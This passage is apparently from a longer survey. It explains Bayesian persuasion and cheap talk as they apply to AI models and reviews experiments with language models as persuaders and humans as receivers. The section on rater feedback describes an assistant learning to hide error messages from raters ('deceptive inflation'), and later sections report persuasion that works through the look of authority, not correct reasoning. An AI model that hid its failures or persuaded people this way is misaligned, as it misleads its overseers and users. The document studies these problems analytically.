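The prosecutor thus gets his full 60 convictions when c is at least 4/7 and none when c is lower. In the last row, 30 guilty and 35 innocent people get the same report, so a judge who reads it puts the chance of guilt at only 46 percent. Different wording can't help the prosecutor, because when he is free he uses whichever reports are most likely to bring a conviction. Every innocent defendant whose case he interferes with gets one of those reports, and there are too few guilty defendants to outweigh them.

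For a prior p and a threshold t, the same calculation gives a lowest workable c of

1 − p(1 − t)/(t(1 − p)).

The shoe company needs its policy to bind only a third of the time. A prosecutor who faces the stricter judge, whose threshold is 0.75, needs it to bind 6/7 of the time. Users who demand better evidence before they act therefore also make it harder for a company to persuade them with an unreliable promise.

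The judge is right in 70 cases in every row of the table. With more than two actions, though, the receiver can gain when commitment weakens. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and her central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 units if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75 percent, 1 unit if it thinks the chance is at least 25 percent but below 75, and nothing if it thinks the chance is lower. If the bank is fully independent, the best report for the leader leaves the firm believing that the chance is either 25 or 75 percent. Investment then averages 1.5 units, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as without any report.

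If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, that report no longer works, because the leader's interference would push the firm's belief after good news below 75 percent. She does best to order a fully revealing report. Investment averages 4/3, and the firm's profit rises to 1/3 because it sometimes learns for certain that the economy is bad. If the bank is independent any less often, even a fully revealing report can't produce the large investment, so investment drops to 1 and the firm's profit returns to 1/4.

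To solve such problems in general, Lipnowski and colleagues add a step to concavification. When the official policy does not bind, the sender chooses the message worth most to him, so no message from the policy can be worth more. They therefore cap v̂ at the sender's payoff from free choice before drawing the concave closure. They prove that whenever a sender can benefit from persuasion, there is some prior and some c at which a slight loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in his payoff. Such drops rarely happen right at c = 1, so a company whose policy is almost always binding usually gets nearly the full commitment payoff.

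*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) lets the sender's payoff also depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, Min shows that a higher chance that the sender's policy is binding never hurts the sender. In Crawford and Sobel's main cheap-talk example, where the sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does, both are strictly better off with some chance of commitment than with none.

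### When outsiders can check only the totals

A company might be unable to prove how its assistant chooses recommendations, but able to show how often it makes each one. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) calls a policy credible if the sender can't gain by reassigning messages among states without changing how often each message is sent. For example, a university that announced certain shares of A's, B's and C's couldn't give everyone an A without being caught.

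This check is enough to make the prosecutor's policy credible. If outsiders know that 60 percent of his reports should be "guilty", he can't report every defendant as guilty. He could still swap the reports on a guilty defendant and an innocent one, but he gains nothing from that, because every conviction is worth the same to him. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. Public totals therefore restore all 60 convictions, even though nobody sees how he investigates.

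But small changes in the sender's payoff can destroy this credibility. Suppose a used-car dealer has 30 good and 70 bad cars. She gets 2 for any car she sells, 1 for a good car she keeps and 0 for a bad car she keeps. If she could commit to a policy, she would do best to pass all the good cars and 30 bad ones. Buyers would take all 60, and she would earn 120. Without commitment, she could instead fail every good car and pass 60 bad ones. Outsiders would still see 60 passes, and she would earn 150 if buyers kept trusting her. Lin and Liu prove that she can't credibly tell buyers anything that would lead them to buy, so she sells nothing.

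A school with the same proportions of strong and weak students has the opposite incentive if placing a strong student is worth 2 to it and placing a weak one is worth 1. Any swap would lower its payoff by 1, so its best policy under commitment is credible. The school gains more from a placement when the employer does too, whereas the dealer gains less from a sale when the car is better. In general, a policy is credible if no reassignment of actions among cases raises the sender's total payoff, a condition called *cyclical monotonicity*.

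The shoe company is exactly on the border between the two, because it earns the same from suitable and unsuitable shoes. Suppose it earned 0.1 more on an unsuitable pair, perhaps because it was old stock. For every 100 users, it could then earn 2 more by switching 20 users whom the shoes suit from "good match" to "weak match", and 20 whom they don't suit from "weak match" to "good match". The number of users who get each message would stay the same, but only 20 of the 80 recommended pairs would suit the buyer. If returns instead cost the company 0.2 for every unsuitable pair, the same swap would lose it 4. Free returns, which the basic model leaves out, can therefore make an assistant's recommendations credible, in addition to protecting the buyer directly.

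### Extra tests that nobody sees

An assistant can follow its announced policy and still mislead users by adding to it. Drug companies must register some trials in advance, but Dai and colleagues note that the companies can run others after approval and sometimes conceal or delay the results. In their model, the sender publicly commits to one test and reports its result. He can then run more tests in private and disclose only the results he likes. The receiver doesn't know how many more tests the sender can run.

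Whether this harms the sender depends on the beliefs his best policy produces. The prosecutor gains nothing from further tests, even if he can hide their results, so he keeps his commitment payoff.

Suppose an assistant sells a basic plan that earns its company 2 and a premium plan that earns 3. A user buys the basic plan if she thinks the chance that the service suits her is at least one third, and the premium plan if she thinks it is at least two thirds. If the prior is one quarter and the assistant can commit to a policy, it does best by telling a quarter of users that the service doesn't suit them. The rest then believe the chance is one third and buy the basic plan, so the company earns 1.5 per user. But the assistant could then privately check whether the service suits each of these remaining users and show the result only to those it suits, who would buy the premium plan. A user who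 suspects this will treat the absence of a result as bad news and may not buy even the basic plan.

Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if the sender could gain by revealing more at that point. They prove that every equilibrium leaves the sender clearly below his commitment payoff if the best policy produces such a belief and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many tests he can run. If the receiver knows the exact number, the sender loses nothing, because he can run that many meaningless tests and publish them all to prove that he is hiding nothing. Users would find it hard to know this number for an assistant that can run another analysis in a second.

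Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, are more optimistic about a similar sender, who can't commit at all but can disclose only verifiable results. They show that under general conditions he can still achieve the full commitment payoff, even if the receiver doesn't know how many experiments he can run. The conclusions differ partly because Dai and colleagues require the receiver to take the results at face value when the sender has disclosed as many tests as he could have run. Arieli and Stewart use a weaker definition of equilibrium that doesn't require this, and they show only that at least one equilibrium gives the sender his commitment payoff.

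### Promises to pay

A contract may be easier to enforce than a signaling policy. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies senders who can say anything but promise in advance to make payments that depend on the true state and the receiver's action. A court or platform verifies the state afterward and enforces the promise.

Suppose the shoe company promises to pay a third party 2 whenever it sells an unsuitable pair. The assistant then has no reason to recommend such shoes, so users can believe its recommendations. The company sells 40 pairs, as it would under full disclosure, and never has to pay.

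The company can do better by drawing at random, for each user, whether the penalty applies. The probability is one third, and only the assistant sees the result. If the penalty applies, the assistant recommends only suitable shoes, and if not, it recommends every pair. Across 100 users, it recommends the 40 suitable pairs and 40 of the 60 unsuitable ones. Users know the odds but not the result, so they are exactly 50 percent confident that a recommended pair is suitable, and they buy all 80. The company gets its full commitment payoff without committing to any signaling policy, and again never pays the penalty. The prosecutor could also replace the binding policy with a penalty for convicting the innocent that applied with probability 4/7, the same figure as the lowest workable c.

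Geffner proves in general that if the sender can use secret lotteries and pays only third parties, his best payoff is the same as in Bayesian persuasion. Finding the best lottery is fast when there are two actions, whereas finding the best single payment scheme is NP-hard. If payments can also go to the receiver, as with a refund, they compensate her for following advice, and the sender can sometimes do better than in Bayesian persuasion.

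More promises don't always lead to better results. If both sides commit to payments at the same time, their total payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments. If the user commits first, for example by promising a technician a tip if a repair works, some equilibrium always maximizes the total, although the worst equilibrium may have a lower total than before. All these contracts require someone to establish the truth after the purchase, which is possible when shoes pinch but much harder for career advice.

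### A binding policy that users have to infer

Now suppose the company always follows its policy but doesn't publish it. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes* studies a user who infers the policy from past rounds. She finds out the true state after each round. When she gets a new message, she counts how often each state followed that message in the past and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities.

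The shoe company's best policy does badly with such a user. "Good match" is right exactly half the time under this policy, so the record she sees will often fall slightly below one half by chance. If she remembers 100 earlier "good match" messages and buys only when at least half of them were right, she has a 54 percent chance of buying, and the company sells about 43 pairs per 100 users instead of 80. If "good match" were right 60 percent of the time, the assistant could say it to only 67 users, but about 98 percent of them would buy. The company would sell about 66 pairs, and the users would gain about 13 in total instead of nothing. So when users have to learn the policy from experience, the company has a commercial reason to give them better information.

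*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* gives an upper bound on what the sender loses in round k, compared with a receiver who knows the policy:

loss ≤ Σ (over messages s) √(p(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s).

Here p(s) is the probability of message s, ν(s) measures how uncertain the receiver's correct posterior is, and d(s) is the distance from that posterior to the nearest belief at which she would change her action. At the original optimum, d is zero for "good match", so the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also grows with the number of messages when they are about equally common, because the receiver then has less experience of each. A chat assistant that words every recommendation differently could be very hard to learn from unless users treat many phrases as the same message.

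The paper then looks for policies that work well with learning receivers. In an example about safety alerts, the best ones it finds use fewer messages and make the right response to each one clearer than the standard optimum does. But the paper assumes that receivers learn the state in every round, whatever they do. A shoe buyer usually finds out only about the pairs she bought, so if early bad luck led her to stop buying, she might never discover that the advice was good enough to follow.

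### Learning from a certified sample

An outside body could speed up this learning by testing the assistant and publishing the results. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* combines this idea with a policy that binds only some of the time. The user doesn't see the policy or know whether it produced a particular message, and she may not know what the company wants. Before she uses the assistant, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of past recommendations with the true state in each case.

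This sample can't show her what the official policy is or what the company does when it is free. It shows only the mixture of the two:

ρ × official policy + (1 − ρ) × free choice,

where ρ is the chance of binding. But the mixture is all she needs in order to decide. In the first three rows of the prosecutor's table, the investigation and the interference differ, yet "guilty" always covers 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. A judge who saw only a certified sample couldn't tell the rows apart, and her best response would be the same in each.

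After the sample, a public test checks whether following each recommendation is the user's best choice given what the sample has revealed. If the test fails, the communication channel closes and she relies on her prior. If it passes, following the recommendations is part of an exact equilibrium. A large enough sample makes passing likely, provided the possible policies are distinguishable and following correct recommendations is strictly better for her than the alternatives. A company whose policy leaves users indifferent, as the standard optimum does, may therefore fail the test by chance however large the sample is.

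The certifier must guarantee that the sample is authentic, that the company couldn't influence it, and that the same system will later serve users. An assistant that behaved better when it recognized a test would violate the second condition, and a silent update after the test would violate the third. The model also takes the official policy as given, so it leaves out why a company would choose to install it.

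### Raters whose beliefs do not adjust

A company might not choose its assistant's signaling policy directly. Developers often train language models on human ratings, so an assistant can learn to report results in a certain way because raters like it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In the paper's model, the way raters form beliefs about the unseen part stays fixed as training changes the system's behavior.

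Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant tries to install 100 programs and succeeds with 40. A rater sees only the log and scores each attempt by how likely she thinks it is to have worked. She gives 0 if the log contains an error message and 0.9 if it doesn't, because in her experience a clean log usually means success. The assistant averages 0.36 if it lets errors appear and 0.90 if it suppresses them, although it installs the same 40 programs either way, so training on these scores rewards hiding the errors.

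Bayesian persuasion rules this out. A rater who knew that the assistant suppressed all errors would learn nothing from a clean log and would give every attempt 0.4. Her beliefs must average to the prior, so hiding errors could never raise the average. The raters in this model are like the shoe buyers who trusted an announced policy that the company didn't follow, except that here nobody needs to have announced a policy or intended to deceive.

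Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the system gives up some real performance to look better. The assistant might spend extra time printing a detailed log of each success, which would raise the score from 0.9 to 1 even if the user would have preferred the result sooner. Lang and colleagues prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, and training on their ratings produces a system that is worse than the best possible one, that system must show at least one of these two failures. A developer who knows exactly what the raters can see, and how they interpret it, can correct for this in some cases. In other cases, different objectives would lead to the same ratings, so the developer could not distinguish them however many ratings were collected.

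Hiding errors benefits the assistant only because the raters' beliefs stay fixed. If the assistant can hide a log but can't forge one, a rater who knows this can treat a missing success message as a failure, just as Grossman's buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty. The assistant would then do best to show its successes, and hiding the other logs would no longer conceal its failures.

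## Language models as senders: what the experiments found

In the theory, the sender calculates his best policy exactly. Four recent studies put a language model in the sender's role and measure what it does. In all four, the receiver is another language model or a statistical program. People in three of the studies rated messages and transcripts or judged what a product description suggests, but they made no decisions of their own. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) draws on the theory of persuasion to argue that simulated receivers need to decide as real people do.

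### Moving another model along a seven-point scale

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took claims from four collections of human arguments, including debate.org and Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. The receiver, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B), starts with a stance on a claim, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender argues for the claim, and its payoff is the receiver's final stance, whether or not the claim is true. The *persuasion gain* is how many points the receiver moves toward supporting the claim, on average. Cheng and You tested 475 cases, once with a single message and once with three rounds of conversation.

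| Sender | Gain from one message | Gain over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Larger models generally gain more, mostly in conversation, but the choice of receiver matters at least as much. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moves Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48.

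Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, with the persuasion gain as its reward. Training raised its gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of Llama-3.3-70B but less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's. The model also improved with receivers it had not trained with. Its gain with Mistral-7B, for instance, rose from 1.34 to 1.67, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one receiver. Even so, the untrained model had moved Mistral-7B much further than the trained model moved Llama-3.1-8B.

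Some of these gains look too large for a Bayesian receiver. If she knows the sender's policy, his messages can't change her estimate of the right answer on average. If she also answers with the point on the scale nearest to her estimate, he can gain only from rounding. For example, she answers 3 when her estimate is 3.4, but 4 if he raises it to 3.5, which he can do most of the time. Rounding can never gain him a full point on average, so gains of 1.27 and 1.48 exceed the limit. A different decision rule could allow more, but a simpler explanation is that these receivers don't account for the sender arguing only one side.

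The study also resembles Bayesian persuasion less than its terminology suggests. The senders write free-form arguments instead of drawing messages from an announced policy, and Cheng and You compare them with each other, not with an optimal policy. They find that stronger senders vary their messages more as a conversation goes on, and interpret this as adaptive disclosure. They want to know how much each message reveals about the state, but they measure how similar the messages are in meaning, and a sender can change the subject without revealing more or less.

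The study had 45 people read 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama-3.1-8B and rate the receiver's decisions. On the whole, they judged its changes in position reasonable in both direction and size. This makes Llama-3.1-8B a more plausible stand-in for a person, but it doesn't show how much the same arguments would sway people.

### A persuader that describes its own policy

A receiver can update correctly only if she knows the sender's policy. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as both sender and receiver, with a game solver that searches for an equilibrium. It reports that this method reproduces classic theoretical results in conversations about recommendation letters, court cases and law enforcement. According to *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the method discloses the sender's policy by writing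 it into the receiver's prompt before the conversation starts. In He and colleagues' own method, the persuader has to explain its policy during the conversation.

The sender conveys its signaling policy by describing what type of speaker it might be. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he will lie about it and a 20 percent chance he will be honest. If he always recommends good cars, the buyer has a complete signaling policy and can apply Bayes' rule. As in the prosecutor example, the seller's best policy is to lie about just enough bad cars to leave the buyer indifferent between buying and not buying.

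In one of the test scenarios, Alice wants her neighbor Bob to try vertical farming. It has a 0.8 probability of working, which would earn him 1, and he loses 5 if it fails. Without advice he expects to lose 0.2, so he declines. The cases where farming works add 0.8 to his expected payoff and the cases where it fails subtract 1, so Alice could recommend it whenever it would work and in 80 percent of the cases where it would fail, and he would still follow her advice. The scenario gives Alice a policy, generated by a language model, that recommends it in only 30 percent of the failing cases. Bob would accept 86 percent of the time under this policy, compared with 96 percent under the best policy for Alice.

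He and colleagues tested persuaders under two conditions. In the first, the persuader was given the probabilities, the payoffs and a policy like Alice's. In the second, the persuader and receiver saw only a description of the situation and had to work out the rest. The table gives the share of proposals that receivers accepted when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader, averaged over five receiver models and 100 scenarios.

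| Persuader's method | Numbers supplied | Numbers not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| States its policy and shows the calculations | 98% | 87% |
| States its policy in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
| Makes a simple appeal | 58% | 84% |
| Uses classical rhetoric | 56% | 86% |

Persuaders who state a policy have a large advantage in the first condition and a much smaller one in the second. The first comparison is somewhat unfair because persuaders were told not to add any benefits of the proposal, so those without a policy had little to argue with. Some differences are hard to see in the second average because the smallest receiver models accepted almost everything. With GPT-5 as the receiver, the everyday-language version succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the two methods without a policy.

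He and colleagues tested whether receivers accept proposals because the reasoning is correct or because it looks mathematical. They replaced the calculations with wrong ones, or with ones in the same format that had no bearing on the decision. Receivers whose prompts explained Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 percent of proposals with correct calculations, 75 percent with irrelevant ones and 56 percent with wrong ones. These receivers notice errors, but irrelevant calculations persuade them almost as well as correct ones. He and colleagues conclude that the appearance of authority contributes more to persuasion than correct Bayesian reasoning does.

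The everyday-language version seems to work partly by misleading receivers. When asked afterward, receivers who had seen calculations knew fairly accurately how often the persuader would recommend a bad option. Those who had heard the same policy in everyday words underestimated this rate by about nine percentage points relative to how often the persuader recommends a good option, so they trusted the persuader more than the stated policy justified.

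The larger problem is that a statement about one's own policy is itself cheap talk. He and colleagues accept this, but suggest that admitting to an 80 percent chance of lying is more believable than claiming to be completely honest. That may be true, but a seller who lied about every bad car could make the same admission. In the experiment, the persuader was instructed to seek acceptance in every speech, and nothing required it to advise against the proposal as often as its stated policy implied. A small pilot with 30 scenarios suggests that the persuader's success is fragile. When receivers reasoned skeptically about its motives, acceptance fell from 97 to 33 percent, and a persuader that addressed their doubts raised it only to 57 percent.

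He and colleagues also asked 25 AI researchers and graduate students to compare pairs of messages for persuasiveness, credibility and three other qualities. They report that these readers preferred messages that state a policy 63 percent of the time, but this figure includes comparisons in which both messages stated one. In the 500 judgments where only one message stated a policy, readers preferred that message about 55 percent of the time. They preferred it 61 percent of the time for persuasiveness and 69 percent for logic, but only 42 percent for emotional resonance. The readers were judging messages addressed to someone else, so their preferences don't measure acceptance rates.

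### Changing the belief a person starts from

In standard Bayesian persuasion, the sender takes the receiver's prior as given. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) lets the sender first influence that prior through a *framing*, a message such as a slogan that is the same in every state. A Bayesian who knew that would learn nothing from the framing, but real people may respond to its wording. Each framing c gives the receiver a prior μ_c. The sender then adds an ordinary signaling policy, and the receiver updates from μ_c by Bayes' rule. The obedience constraint therefore uses μ_c, while the sender calculates his payoff with the true probabilities.

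In the shoe example, 40 percent of pairs suit the user. Suppose a slogan makes her think 45 percent do. The assistant can then recommend 82 percent of the unsuitable pairs, instead of the two thirds it could recommend if her prior were correct. It sells 89 pairs to 100 users, who lose 9 in total. If the slogan raised her prior to 50 percent, she would buy every pair without any recommendation.

A tiny change in the judge's prior belief can be enough to change her decision. Dütting and colleagues give a version of the prosecutor's case in which 33 percent of defendants are guilty. Under a fixed policy, the prosecutor recommends conviction for all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. (The paper swaps the guilty and the innocent here, which appears to be a slip.) A judge who hears "convict" then puts the chance of guilt at 49.6 percent, just below the 50 percent she needs to convict,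 so she acquits. If a choice of words raises her prior from 33 percent to one third, the chance of guilt reaches exactly 50 percent, and convictions rise from none to about two thirds of all cases.

Such jumps make it hard to optimize the framing when the signaling policy is fixed. Each message has its own threshold, so the sender needs one prior from which as many messages as possible lead to the action he wants. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding such a prior is NP-hard, even if the sender could induce any prior and knew exactly which framing would induce it. They also show that for almost all payoffs, his result jumps at some prior if at least one message can occur in every state. A slight error in predicting how people will read a slogan could then make the framing fail.

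The problem is easier if the sender chooses the framing and the policy together, because he can adjust the recommendations to fit the new prior. His best payoff then changes continuously with the prior, so a small error in predicting the prior lowers his payoff only slightly. Dütting and colleagues give an algorithm that does at least as well as the best exact solution if the receiver will accept advice slightly worse than her best option. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is somewhat slower than polynomial. They leave open how hard the exact problem is.

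The experiment uses a fictional outdoor clothing brand that wants to sell to people who care more about style. Its products are either chic or functional, and either durable or not. The slogan and product description are the framing, and the discounts are the signals. One language model writes a framing, another estimates what a typical customer would believe after reading it, and a third scores whether the text is accurate. A linear program then finds the best discount policy for that belief. The first model receives the resulting score and writes a new framing.

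Dütting and colleagues checked the estimated beliefs by showing 55 people a real description by the clothing company Patagonia. They asked which of two kinds of product it suggested more strongly from the target customer's point of view, and used a statistical model to turn the answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4's were further off but ranked the four kinds of product in the same order. This check is the best evidence in the four studies that a language model can predict how people will read a text, but it used only one text, and the participants were guessing what someone else would think.

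When GPT-5.2 simulated the customer, both models wrote framings that scored higher than Patagonia's text, and Claude Sonnet 4's best framing scored higher than GPT-5.2's. These scores measure what GPT-5.2 expects the customer to believe, not whether anyone would buy more or whether Patagonia's text suits its own customers.

### The partitions that cheap talk predicts

A sender who cannot commit can use only cheap talk. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested language models in Crawford and Sobel's main example. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. The receiver wants her action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by a *bias* b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it prefers.

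Suppose b is 0.12. If the receiver believed any number the sender named, he would add 0.12 to the truth. She would foresee this and subtract it, so he would add more, and exact reports would lose their meaning. But he can still say "low" or "high". Let t be the boundary between the two. After "low" the receiver chooses the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and after "high" she chooses (t + 1)/2. A sender who sees exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, so his ideal action has to be halfway between her two responses:

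t + 0.12 = t/2 + 1/4, which gives t = 0.26.

If the state is below 0.26, the sender says "low" and the receiver chooses 0.13. Otherwise he says "high" and she chooses 0.63. Neither can gain by doing something else.

By the same reasoning, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.12, the second interval would have to be at least 0.48 long and a third at least 0.96, which together exceed the whole range. No equilibrium can therefore have more than two intervals. A smaller bias allows more.

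### What the models did

Hasani Balyani and colleagues preregistered their study with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, for a total of 39,569 calls. Each call gave the model the state, the bias and its payoff rule, and the model wrote one message.

The main measure is *normalized mutual information*. It is 1 if the messages identify the state to the nearest twentieth of the range and 0 if they carry no information about it. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its replies.

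| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information predicted | Information observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As predicted, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They behaved almost the same whether the prompt stressed their own payoff or honesty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than the theory predicts.

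The models usually reported the true state plus their bias. If the state was 0.40 and the bias 0.12, a typical message was "0.52". Whether this counts as truthful, as the paper's title claims, depends on the receiver. A receiver who knows that the models add their bias subtracts 0.12 and learns the exact state, but one who takes the number at face value does exactly what the sender wants.

The receiver in the study is a statistical program that learns from the recorded messages which states they correspond to, so it corrects for the exaggeration. With this receiver, revealing everything is also the sender's best choice. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.0144 from revealing everything and 0.0496 from using the two intervals. The two-interval equilibrium is stable only when the receiver is also choosing the best response to a sender that uses intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues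 therefore say that the experiment can't show what these models would do if vagueness benefited the sender.

The experiments also tested whether the models could find the partition at all. When the prompt gave the correct number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. The other two reasoning models did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four older models almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossible number, only Gemini 3.5 Flash ever gave the true partition, in 9 to 35 percent of messages. The other models may have been applying a remembered formula to whatever number they received, since the formula is standard and probably in their training data.

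The first version of the analysis missed these results because its program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and "[0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80 percent of its messages at the smallest bias, but the program recorded only two intervals. The researchers corrected the program and also counted correct intervals directly from the text, a method that doesn't require a statistical model of the receiver.

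### Cheap talk or persuasion?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk describes assistants better than Bayesian persuasion does, because an assistant usually writes its answer after receiving the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. This is a good argument about a single answer, but over many answers a deployed model behaves fairly regularly, and a receiver who learns the pattern is in much the same position as one who knows the policy.

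Their own experiment illustrates this. The program that plays the receiver knows how each model tends to report and responds to that, as the receiver does in Bayesian persuasion. In that framework, a sender with these payoffs does best to disclose everything, however large his bias. So cheap talk seems the better model for a new user who has no record of an assistant's past behavior, and persuasion the better model for someone who can study an assistant that stays the same.

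### Whether any model found an optimal policy

None of the four studies shows a model working out, unprompted, a policy that reveals just enough to persuade, as the prosecutor's does. In the cheap-talk game, the models' reports carry almost as much information as the best policy under commitment, but that policy is full disclosure, and the models get close to it by adding the bias to the state, which requires no strategic reasoning. He and colleagues give their persuader a policy in one condition and measure only how often it succeeds in the other. In the clothing experiment, the linear program finds the discount policy, rather than a model. The reasoning models never used the equilibrium partition without a hint, although they correctly answered 91 percent of test questions about both sides' ideal actions.

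Newer versions have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies. The sizes of the persuasion gains, the acceptance rates and the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a simulated customer all depend on the particular models and may be out of date. For example, all four newer models could state the partition, which the four older ones could almost never do. Models in both groups tended to state the truth plus the bias, so a newer model won't necessarily stop doing this. The predicted partitions and the hardness results for framing are mathematical and don't depend on any model.

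## People as receivers: experiments with designed signals and AI predictions

The prosecutor gets his 60 convictions only if the judge works out that the chance of guilt is exactly 50 percent and then convicts every time. A real person may draw the wrong conclusion from a message, or draw the right one and act on it inconsistently. The programs that played the receiver for the language models can't show how often people do either.

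### Guessing which urn

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested both steps with 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker answered 20 questions. In each question, a computer picked urn X or urn Y and drew a ball from it. The workers knew how likely each urn was to be picked and what share of its balls were red or blue. They saw the color of the drawn ball, guessed which urn it came from, and earned three cents if they were right.

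The urn is the state, and the contents of the two urns are the signaling policy. About half the workers had a prior of 40 percent for urn X, and the others had a prior of 20 percent. For each group, Tang and Ho designed eight pairs of urns, so that a red ball should lead to a posterior of 20 percent with the first pair, 30 percent with the second, and so on up to 90 percent. To produce a posterior of 50 percent, for example, they filled urn X with only red balls and made urn Y 25 percent red for the group with the 20 percent prior and 67 percent red for the group with the 40 percent prior.

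The two groups did not always respond in the same way when the posterior was the same, as Bayesian workers would. The share who chose X also rose gradually, in an S-shaped curve, whereas Bayesian workers would switch abruptly from Y to X at 50 percent. Individual workers may not have chosen at random, since a mixture of people with sharp but different cutoffs would produce a similar curve. A sender who wants to persuade as many people as possible faces the same curve either way.

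Tang and Ho propose two changes to the Bayesian model. First, the receiver's belief lies between the correct posterior and a fixed reference belief, which can depend on her prior. Second, she follows the Boltzmann rule, so she usually but not always picks the option that looks better. Economists call this *quantal response*. Tang and Ho fitted their model to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Its error was 0.05 for the group with the lower prior and 0.04 for the other, compared with 0.12 for the Bayesian model in both groups. Both models allowed for some workers guessing at random, so careless workers alone don't explain the difference.

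Noisy choice changes the sender's best policy. Suppose the judge works out the correct belief μ but convicts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(2μ − 1))).

With β = 5, the judge convicts only half the time when she thinks guilt is 50 percent likely, so the prosecutor's original policy produces about 30 convictions instead of 60. He does better by incriminating about 14 innocent people instead of 30. A "guilty" result then raises her belief to 68 percent, she convicts 85 percent of the time, and he gets about 38 convictions. The judge gains much more. She is right in about 83 cases out of 100, compared with 70 under the original policy, because he has to give her better evidence to make up for her unreliability.

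The workers' choices show a similar pattern. For the group with the higher prior, a sender who wanted people to choose X would have done best if a red ball justified a belief in X of between 60 and 70 percent. Under the standard theory, the best level is exactly 50 percent. But the stakes were tiny, and in nearly every pair of urns, X contained only red balls. Tang and Ho caution that people might respond differently to the same information in another form.

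### A policy fitted to what people do

If people don't follow the standard model, a sender can learn how they behave and design a policy for that behavior. *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tried this with 300 workers who decided whether to buy products of unknown quality. For each product, the workers saw the prior, the result of an inspection, and how often the inspection gave each result for good and bad products. They earned points for buying a good product or refusing a bad one.

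The Bayesian model correctly predicted 56 percent of the first 100 workers' decisions, little better than chance. Tang and Ho's model predicted 74 percent, and a neural network trained on those decisions predicted 77 percent. A second neural network then searched for the inspection policy that would sell the most products to people who behaved as the first network predicted.

Yu and colleagues randomly assigned the other 200 workers to one of four policies:

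| Policy | Share of products sold | Buyers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 49% | 0.663 |
| Best for Bayesian buyers | 52% | 0.634 |
| Best for buyers who follow Tang and Ho's model | 62% | 0.565 |
| Best for buyers who follow the neural network | 67% | 0.532 |

The better a policy's model predicted people's choices, the more the seller sold and the less the buyers earned. The theory's optimal policy was barely better for the seller than a random one, so a seller relying on it would have missed most of the possible gain.

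The noisy judge did better when the prosecutor adapted to her, but these buyers did worse. The experiment doesn't show why. One possible reason is that the judge's beliefs were correct and only her choices were noisy, while real people may also interpret some inspection results too favorably. A seller could use a network trained on their choices to find those results and produce more of them.

People who misread the evidence can end up worse off than they would be with no information. All four groups bought with an inspection, so the experiment can't show whether the best-selling policy left its buyers worse off than having no inspection would have. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a sender with an accurate model of people can exploit them, and suggest adding noise to the behavioral data or regulating which policies companies may use.

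### When the sender is also a person

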